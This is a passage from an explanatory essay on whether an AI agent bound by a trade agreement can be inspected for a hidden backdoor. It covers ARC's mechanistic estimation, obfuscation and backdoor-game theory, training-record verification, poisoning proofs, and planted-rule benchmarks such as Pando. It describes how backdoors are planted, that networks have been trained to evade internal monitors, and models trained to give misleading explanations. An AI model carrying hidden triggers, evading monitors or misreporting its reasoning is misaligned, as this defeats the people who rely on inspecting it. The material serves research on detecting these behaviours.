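- In between, both neurons are active and Δ = (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁. This has the right sign throughout only if the two coefficients are equal.

A negative x₀ gives three more cases of the same form. In both in-between regions, training has made the coefficients equal to within about one part in 2,048. All the errors therefore fall in two thin wedges between the line x₁ = x₀ and the network's slightly tilted boundary. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by 1/2,048 turns the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so the point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction, and the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. This estimate is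 very close to the measured rate and took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

The derivation also shows that the network can go wrong only when the two numbers have the same sign and differ by no more than about one part in 2,000. An inspector could certify its answer for every other pair, including pairs that nobody has tried.

ARC puts the surprise of this explanation at 40 bits:

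- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions where only one neuron is active
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation used to select the network, since training probably had to tune those coefficients until they were almost equal. The middle four bits are arguably double-counted, because the derivation above already gets those comparisons from the sizes of a, b, c and d. The near-equality still accounts for most of the total.

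Checking the regions one at a time stops working for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network ARC analysed has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers correctly 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and considers the network more or less understood.

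ARC has not yet fully explained a third network, which handles ten numbers with 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers identified what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number seen so far, up to the second-most-recent input, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. Using this idea, they built a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and the researchers could not match most of its neurons to those in their own design. They also couldn't turn what they knew into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, even though most interpretability researchers would find their account of the five neurons convincing. When ARC announced a public contest on related problems in 2026, it still described good estimates for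 trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

### Competing with sampling

ARC's 2025 *Competing with sampling* sets a more practical target than full understanding, which is to estimate a network's average output mechanistically, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling with 1/ε² runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so ε = 1% takes 10,000 runs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of parameters, that lets a deductive method match sampling's accuracy in the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

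ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is that a mechanistic method must never assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude argument gives an average output of 0, and a hundred trial inputs all produce 1. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, counting the hundred known outputs as 1 and leaving the rest at 0, because it has no structural reason to extend the result to them. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the method may change its estimate only when given that explanation. An inspector has good reason to want this rule when an agent might behave differently under test.

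Structure can also make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose the tariff agent breaks its promise only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million, and the inspector knows they are independent. The chance of a betrayal is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by testing the whole agent would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating each condition separately would take about three million in total. ARC calls this kind of problem low probability estimation. It is the main application ARC has in mind, because catastrophic behaviour may never appear in samples.

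As stated, an explanation could satisfy the conjecture trivially by containing the answer, so ARC requires good estimates on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. It does not require a good estimate for every question, because an adversary could choose one that the explanation doesn't help with. The trade partner's question about close elections and struggling steel mills is not randomly chosen, so meeting ARC's requirement would not guarantee a good estimate for it.

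### Passing a distribution through the layers

The most developed method is cumulant propagation. It describes the whole input distribution by its cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them, instead of running individual inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are the means of the neurons' values, second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method calculates the effect of multiplying by weights exactly, but it has to approximate the effect of a nonlinear function such as ReLU. This approximation improves as the method tracks higher-order cumulants.

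A small example shows how treating values inside a network as Gaussian causes error. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating that difference as Gaussian gives an estimate of 0.329 for the average of ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)). Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, but the true value is 0.282. The Gaussian approximation is poor here because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so that sum is much closer to Gaussian and the corrections are smaller.

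*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives theorems and working code for estimating a network's average output over Gaussian inputs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The paper considers MLPs of width n with a fixed number of layers and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian. To reach a squared error of order ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The method in the first theorem matches that time. The method in the second reduces it to n/ε² when ε² is at most of order 1/n², an improvement by a factor of the width. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mostly use ReLU.

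In experiments on networks of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four layers, the factor was generally between 10 and 100, and it exceeded 100 for some amounts of compute. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most about a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order tracked. If so, the method should be less accurate for deeper networks and more accurate for wider ones.

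The results on rare events matter most for certification. Wu and colleagues replaced the final step of the network with a test for whether a value exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. They gave their method about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need. Sampling that many times does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The method kept its relative error under 30% at probabilities of roughly 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

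The method reads the weights of one network, but all of these theorems guarantee only that its squared error is small on average over random weights, so it can still be badly wrong for a few unusual networks. A trained network is unusual almost by definition, since training searches for weights that do something random ones don't. A network that its owner selected in order to deceive a partner would be even more unusual. Wu and colleagues list both learned and adversarially chosen networks as open problems.

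### A contest on random networks

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a public contest on the random case. According to AIcrowd, the task was to write a program that receives a random network's weights and predicts its average activations within a fixed computing budget. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

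The results of the first phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, did not support this. The organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of entrants' write-ups that one entrant compiled with the help of a language model, ARC's third-order method had a 46-fold advantage over sampling at four layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage at 32, where it was also unstable. Errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulate. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

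In an update to the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that several teams using sampling methods replaced random inputs with a carefully spaced set of 66,048. One entrant then proved that, for an idealised network of this depth and infinite width, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights on the inputs could reduce the error measure by more than about 0.02%. Further gains therefore have to come from using less computation or from adapting to the particular network, which requires using the network's weights. Another team compressed the fourth-order information to a few numbers per layer and cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but the resulting error was still nearly eight times that of the carefully spaced inputs on the same networks.

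For the second phase, which closed to submissions in October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowers the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which is also the ratio in Wu and colleagues' successful four-layer experiments. Under the conjectured error formula, the change would cut the error at third order by a factor of 8³ = 512, ignoring the constant. One entry from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave three quarters of the weight to a deductive estimate and one quarter to sampling, and scored about 25% better than its baseline.

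The contest is a harsh test of deductive methods because it scored ordinary averages, which sampling estimates well. An inspector cares most about rare events, which seldom appear in samples. The test is also mild in one respect, since random networks contain no learned structure, yet deductive methods already perform poorly on deep random networks.

### What training adds

A method like this can miss learned structure if it tracks only means and covariances. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, but two together determine the third. The method would treat all three as independent, because their dependence first appears in the third-order cumulant. Similarly, an election clause that requires ten conditions to coincide might not show up below the tenth order, and a layer of 256 neurons has more than 10¹⁷ cumulants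 of that order. No method can track them all, so there must be some way to identify the ones that matter.

ARC has tried to supply an explanation, which it also calls advice, for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. It does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work for this network, because in the worst case the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. The advice instead records how the output depends on combinations of inputs, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn this alongside training. ARC had made substantial progress by late 2025 but had not finished, and it calls even this case a fairly narrow setting.

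Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), writes that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Winer's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games without training on human games, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. That description is very short, but recovering the weights from it takes enormous computing power, so useful advice might be a series of longer descriptions that are each quicker to run. ARC plans to collect advice during training, partly because the structure could be hidden in the finished network.

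When the inspector and the committer are different parties, the inspector may have reason to distrust the advice. ARC does not require the estimator to check that its advice is true. It argues that this is acceptable if a known procedure produces the advice together with the network, because the procedure then carries a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness of training. But the tariff partner would be relying on advice from the country it is trying to check. That country could also train many agents and submit the one whose estimate is furthest off, and a guarantee that holds on average over training runs does not protect against this unless the advice also reflects the selection. ARC considers a version with verifiable advice, but it would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters in the network.

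### Inputs from the real world

The theorems also assume that inputs are Gaussian noise, but no formula describes the documents that a tariff agent reads. Winer proposes learning the input distribution from examples and then deducing how the network behaves on it. In the simplest case, the inspector knows that the inputs follow a bell curve of known width and estimates its centre from samples. Deducing the network's average output from that curve is somewhat more accurate than averaging its outputs on the same samples.

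This seems to bring back the assumption that mechanistic methods exclude, that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer answers that training has optimised the network's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way. Sampling is therefore a safe way to learn about the world, as long as the analysis of the network remains deductive. Winer makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. This exception matters for a trade agreement because governments and lobbyists write many of the documents the agent reads, and they may choose their words to influence it.

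It can also be hard to separate facts about the world from facts about the network. A language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a brute fact, and no analysis of its weights will explain why a man of that name became famous. But an explanation of an agent's behaviour is worthless if the analyst may accept "the agent keeps its agreements" as another brute fact. ARC currently holds that everything inside a computation needs an explanation and that only facts about the outside world may come from data. This rules out the worthless explanation in principle, since whether the agent keeps its agreements depends on its own computation. In practice, the agent may also call a search engine, consult another AI system or negotiate with people, and the analyst then has to decide how much of their behaviour to take as given. *Returning to ARC* lists separating "learning about the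 environment" from "testing computational machinery" among the goals that ARC has yet to reach.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

Even if all of this worked, the result would be an estimated failure rate over some distribution of inputs. ARC would cover unusual situations by searching for the distribution with the highest estimated failure rate. For the tariff agent, whose promise is fairly easy to define, a search program could shift probability towards close elections, steel closures or anything else that raised the estimate. This would address the worry that failures are concentrated in months the inspector would not think to test. However, the estimate would have to be accurate on whatever distributions the search produces, and the search will tend to find those where the estimate is least accurate.

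A low estimated failure rate on every distribution in the search would still not give a worst-case guarantee. If the agent's input is a string of n bits and all strings are equally likely, a single bad string has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. An estimate rules out such a string only if the estimate plus its largest possible error is below 2⁻ⁿ. For a 1,000-bit input, about one sentence of text, 2⁻ⁿ is roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The known error bounds also limit only the average error, not the error for any one network.

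*Returning to ARC*, a post from ARC's leadership, separates the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the author considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that an automated search running alongside training could keep up. The author gives this a less than 50% chance. The post estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. It also says that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant probability that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

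## What theory says when the designer wants to mislead the inspector

A committer who gains by being misread is harder to inspect than one whose network is hard to read by accident. Accidentally opaque networks can puzzle their owners as much as their inspectors, and the parts an inspector fails to understand may hold an unwelcome surprise, but nobody arranged those parts to evade inspection. Suppose, by contrast, that a country wants its partner's low tariffs and also the freedom to raise its own before elections. It will look for an agent whose rule for raising tariffs before elections sits where the inspector's method is weakest.

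### Who moves first

Suppose an inspector has a method that misses a hidden election clause in only 1% of the agents that have one. If the committer must submit its agent before it knows the method, a dishonest agent passes 1% of the time. If the committer learns the method first, it can train many agents with the clause, inspect them itself and submit one that passes. With 300 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, the committer has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The 1% miss rate doesn't apply to the submitted agent because the committer selected it for passing. Estimates that are accurate only on average over networks have the same weakness.

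Researchers have already trained networks to evade particular internal monitors, so the danger is practical. An inspector could keep its method secret, but then nobody else could check that the method works, and the committer could still prepare for every published method. It is safer for the inspector to make the committer hand over its network first, and then pick at random among many possible checks.

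### The obfuscation argument

A determined designer might be able to defeat every practical inspection method, including those not yet invented. Winer of ARC bases this worry on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but becomes unreadable. Suppose someone could rewrite a network so thoroughly that no efficient observer (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) could learn anything from the weights beyond the network's input-output behaviour. The observer could then learn about the network only by running it, and because they could try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, they might never find an exception to its usual behaviour on a rare input.

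Indistinguishability obfuscation is a slightly weaker alternative. It rewrites programs so that if two have the same size and exactly the same behaviour, their rewritten versions cannot be told apart efficiently. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes an impractically slow way to do this, by replacing each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size and behaviour. The replacement does not depend on how the original was written. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient version based on well-studied assumptions.

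This guarantee does not hide an exception by itself, because a program with an exception behaves differently from one without. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from ARC, close the gap with a function whose answers look random to anyone who lacks a secret key. Their proof compares three programs, all obfuscated:

- Program A computes the function with the full key.
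- Program B has a damaged key that works on every input except one, x\*, and it stores the correct answer for x\*.
- Program C is the same as B but stores the wrong answer for x\*.

A and B behave identically, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. B and C differ in one stored bit, and the damaged key does not reveal which value is right. So no efficient observer can tell A from C, even one who knows x\*.

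The proof shows that such programs can exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in some looser sense. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) answers the objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer" (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training algorithm) with the hypothesis that ordinary safety training can have the same effect as deliberate obfuscation. Even if the objection is right, it should not much reassure a trade partner, because a committer can hire cryptographers and does not have to get its weights from training.

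Another reason the proof fits the tariff case imperfectly is that its function looks random everywhere, so nobody without the key can tell which answer to x\* is right. The trade partner, however, knows what the agent should do in a month when both sides complied, and would recognise a breach immediately. The partner's difficulty is finding a month in which the agent would breach. On that problem, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions and for at least one kind of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden exception that a secret trigger activates) that no efficient inspector can detect in the finished model, even with full access to its weights.

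### ARC's backdoor game

Because of that result, Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single input at the moment the model receives it. Their game concerns functions that answer yes or no, and it has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from a stated class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
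3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw random examples of its answers, and must accept or reject.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f\*, and also wins if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable if the defender has a single method that wins with high probability against every attacker. In the tariff case, f would be the agent as promised, f\* the agent with an election clause, and x\* a month in which the clause applies.

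The defender has a chance because the trigger, x\*, is random. If the attacker could choose x\*, it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original. The attacker must also fix f before seeing x\*. Otherwise, it could start from a function with an exception at x\* and "insert" a backdoor by removing the exception.

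A dishonest country picks its own trigger, and its trade partner has to find that trigger among all possible months, which is harder than the defender's job in the game. If no defender can win the game, the partner cannot expect to succeed either, but a defence that wins the game may not help the partner.

### Which classes a defender can protect

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension, d, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance is about 1 − (a constant) × d × ε, or one half if that is larger.

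The defender wins by retraining the function on samples of its own outputs. It draws at most 1/(5ε) examples from the suspect function, fits a new function to them and evaluates the new function on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and rejects if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. This works because a sample of that size has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which the backdoored function f\* differs from the original f, so most of the retrained functions are fitted to data without the backdoor.

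Oddly, this makes rarer exceptions easier to catch. With the constants in the proof sketch, a defender facing a class of VC dimension one million wins 99% of the time if the exception affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 billion. For a VC dimension of one thousand, the threshold is about one in 1.5 million. The guarantee doesn't cover more common exceptions, but an inspector who can recognise a breach on sight has a better chance of finding those through ordinary testing than rarer ones.

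The method that achieves this bound takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can approximate any function in the class well from random examples. Some classes that are not efficiently learnable also have an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random functions, each with one input whose answer someone may have overwritten. No fast algorithm can learn such a function, but the defender can read its description and check whether the suspect input is the overwritten one. This example depends on an idealised source of randomness or an enormous lookup table, and they leave a more practical version as a conjecture.

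Polynomial-size circuits, at the other extreme, are about as expressive as neural networks, and the three-program proof applies to them. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

Decision trees are easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If every input is equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives one input in 2ᵏ. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and f\* differs from f on at most one input in 2⁴¹. Let j and k be the depths of the leaves that x\* reaches in f and f\*. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least 1/2ʲ⁺ᵏ of the total, so j + k is at least 41. The chance that a random input reaches a leaf deeper than 20 in f is at most 1,000/2²¹, or about 0.05%. So f\* almost certainly answers x\* from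 a leaf deeper than 20, and the defender only needs to reject inputs that reach a leaf that deep.

This defence never runs the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses the mechanism that produced the answer, and they hope for similar defences in richer classes. Boolean formulas, which are built from AND, OR and NOT, are a natural class to try next, but nobody knows whether that class is efficiently defendable. Thomas Read showed that it is not enough to look for gates in a state that random inputs rarely produce. Read's formula differs from a simple one on a single input, yet under random inputs every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time. An inspector who searches a neural network for rarely active parts could fail in the same way.

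### What an honest committer can offer

An honest committer who wants to be distinguishable from a dishonest one can give the inspector more than the finished weights, such as a record of the training run. *OVIG* (2026) notes that checks of a model's final behaviour do not establish that its provider followed the declared training process. Cryptographic proofs of training could establish this, but they still require a lot of computation for large models. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks that require less computation, including a way for the trainer to commit to the random seed in advance.

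*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of every training update, including compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. The system then replays about 1% of the updates. The trainer must commit to each update before learning whether it will be replayed, and this order of moves favours the inspector. If replay were the only safeguard, a trainer who falsified one update would escape 99% of the time, but one who falsified 300 would escape only 5% of the time. In tests, the system caught almost every substitution of training text that was large enough, by earlier researchers' estimates, to poison a model. It slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. The design assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter the sealed program that signs the record.

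An authentic record shows which data and updates produced the network, but not what the network will do. The declared data might itself teach the election clause. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a rule which enters only through the labels of training examples cannot have cryptographic protection. If training can install the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and recover it.

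Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the secret rule depended on whether the number in a certain position was at least 512. When attackers and defenders each had 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, and neither side did better than chance.

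However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which the trade partner lacks. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to search for likely triggers with an existing tool. When the trigger was one or two phrases, searching made the defender's task no harder. When the trigger was ten phrases that had to appear together, most runs failed within 10,000 examples. A full training record would contain the attacker's examples, but they would be unmarked. In the tariff agent's data, they would look like ordinary months in which a country raised its tariffs.

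The theorem also covers only labels. An attacker could instead tamper with the randomness of training, edit the weights directly, optimise the training inputs against a secret key, or have the model consult an outside system. A useful record has to rule out all of these, including work done before the run began. It should also show how many other agents the committer trained and discarded, because a record can be genuine even when its agent was the only one in 300 to pass.

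Joint or third-party training would remove that choice if neither country could pick the seed or rerun the training. The agent's opacity would then be closer to accidental, and average-case estimates are more useful for that kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a less drastic arrangement, in which the developer gives its complete training transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, and the centre reruns parts of it. According to the report, this should verify practically every property of the run, such as the architecture and the data. Neither arrangement explains what the network learned, and either country could still slip slanted documents into the data.

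Handing over a transcript may also expose secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that avoids this. The provider makes cryptographic commitments to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the value of any function of the data or weights without seeing either, but they still have to know which function to request.

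The committer could also restrict itself to a class of models that the inspector can handle. The survey's example is Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree's training obeyed fairness constraints while keeping the tree and its data private. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors without detecting them. For functions that are close to linear or to a polynomial, the method uses queries and random samples to compute a trustworthy output for a given input. But a decision tree cannot read diplomatic messages, and the election clause could be hidden in any network that read them for the tree.

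A smaller network built to enforce this one promise could read only the two countries' published tariff rates and block any increase the agreement forbids. With a few hundred neurons, it would be small enough to verify exactly. The proof would not show that the published rates are accurate, and, as with a simple tariff program, something would still have to bind the country to the network's decisions.

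### Whether the inspector has to watch the training

Winer writes that monitoring the training process is "necessary to create adversarially robust probes". The estimator would record each fact as the model learns it, so the model could not base a harmful plan on knowledge the estimator lacks. Cryptography suggests that extracting all those facts from the finished weights would be infeasible.

Checking a model does not always require a training record. The depth check protects decision trees without one, and the methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do not need one either. For neural networks in general, the obfuscation proof shows that no efficient method can judge every set of finished weights correctly. But a trade partner can turn away any network it cannot verify, whether or not the committer is honest, much as DUPOC defects against programs it cannot analyse. An honest committer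 would then have to submit either a network with a proof that the partner can check or one simple enough to read. However, the partner would have to turn away nearly every large network that exists today.

To certify those networks, an inspector needs extra information. The training history is an obvious candidate, but nobody has proved that it is enough. ARC's case for it rests partly on an analogy with the three-program construction, where a defender who held the full key could compute the right answer to x\* and spot the backdoor at once. But a key is short and easy to use, whereas the record of an ordinary training run is a vast list of small numerical changes that may be as hard to interpret as the weights. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding sufficiently specific explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, because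 there is no simple intuitive reason to expect the problem to be tractable. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation. A theorem about that version would be the first real test of whether watching the training helps against an adversary.

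## Tests on networks whose decision rule is known in advance

Researchers have to measure how often today's tools succeed on real networks, because they can't work it out from theory. They can't measure it on an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows that network's decision rule in advance. If experts examine the tariff agent and find no election clause, the agent may not have one, or the experts may have missed it. Researchers therefore build planted networks, which contain a mechanism they chose, and check whether an inspector finds it.

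To find out which checks can tell a true circuit from a false one, researchers also need networks whose true circuits they already know. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that researchers use several competing checks for a claimed circuit, and that different ways of switching components off give different results.

### Compiled and constrained networks

The most direct way to get a network with a known decision rule is to write its weights instead of training them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the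 current position. For the string "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the 14 activation dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. A correct explanation of this network has to contain the marking step and the averaging step, and nothing else.

Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that no two features share a dimension, so a method that works on them may fail on trained networks, which are much messier. They instead train a transformer to follow a known program. During training, they run the network on one input while copying in some activations from a run on another input. They make the matching swap in the program and penalise any difference between the network's output and the program's. With this penalty alone, parts of the network that match nothing in the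 program can still affect the output. The researchers therefore add a second penalty whenever a swap in one of those parts changes the answer.

InterpBench provides 86 small networks whose decision rules are known in advance, and uses 16 of them to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, found no clear difference between the two.

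Even in these networks, the decision rule is known only approximately. The extra penalty applies to inputs like those used in training, and parts outside the circuit may matter on other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some of those parts affected the output. They note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but also that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate. So people who train a network to follow a known program still can't be fully sure how it works on inputs unlike its training data.

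### A hidden rule in a language model

The tariff agent reads documents, so a closer test would use a language model. Researchers can plant a rule in one by finetuning it, that is, training it further on examples that follow the rule. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did this 720 times in *Pando* (2026), using Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each finetuned model reads a description with ten named fields and answers a yes-or-no question about buying a car, choosing a film or judging whether a request violates a policy. Its hidden rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4, where depth is the number of fields the rule depends on.

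In one example of a depth-3 rule, the model answers that a request violates policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Suppose a request has low oversight, no logging and a risk of 90, so the answer is yes. Its description also mentions an unauthorised user, a trust score of 22 out of 100 and a complexity of 85, none of which affects the answer. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to explain their answers faithfully, so these would cite oversight, logging and risk. They trained another third to mislead, so these would give the same answer but cite the unauthorised user, the low trust score and the complexity. The remaining models had no training in explanation, and mostly gave no explanation or made one up.

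Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations to deal with what they call the elicitation confounder. If a model will reveal its rule when someone asks in the right way, an investigator with an interpretability tool may succeed through good questioning, and the tool will get the credit. A fair test compares the tool with questioning alone. They also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

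Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the input itself provide. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the investigator would have learned from the model anyway, I is zero.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, received ten descriptions with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on the same descriptions. It then wrote down a guess at the rule the model was following, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other descriptions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for models without training in explanation. The averages are uncertain by slightly more than ±2 percentage points.

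| Investigator's information | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 |
| Examples and gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 |
| Examples and SAE features | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 |

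The two methods that helped both work backwards from the answer. The gradient method subtracts the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and calculates how strongly a tiny change in each input word would affect the difference. It then adds up the results for the words in each field. Relevance patching is similar but uses modified rules to pass credit back through the layers. SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

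When the models' explanations were faithful, asking a model for its reason gave 81.8% accuracy, higher than any white-box tool. When the explanations were misleading, asking gave 73.1%, lower than using the ten examples alone. Relevance patching still reached 78.7% on the misleading models, so its benefit did not depend on truthful explanations, which is the property a trade partner would want most.

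But the benefit of relevance patching was modest. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It averaged 77.1% without access to the models' internals, achieving nearly half of relevance patching's gain over the examples alone. The program had the advantage of being designed for decision trees.

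The tools' limits are clearer at depth 4. A tree of that depth has 16 branches, so ten examples leave at least six uncovered and cannot establish what the model does there. A tool that exposed the mechanism could fill that gap, but no method scored above about 61%, compared with 50% for coin flips. The investigator named 46% of the fields that mattered, or fewer than two of the four, with relevance patching, and 28% without a tool. If the tariff agent's rule had four conditions, the election could easily be among those the inspector missed.

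The test is harder than the trade partner's task in one respect, because the partner can run the network as often as it likes and so could change one field at a time to see which changes affect the answer. Zhong and colleagues used this method, with 10,000 changes per field, to confirm which fields each model relied on. The advantage of relevance patching also shrinks with more examples, from about ten points with three examples to under five with ten.

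In other respects the test is much easier. The fields have names, and each tree's splits are roughly balanced, so even at depth 4 a typical branch covers about one description in 16. An election clause, by contrast, might apply in one month in a thousand and depend on something that no field records.

### Reading the topic instead of the decision

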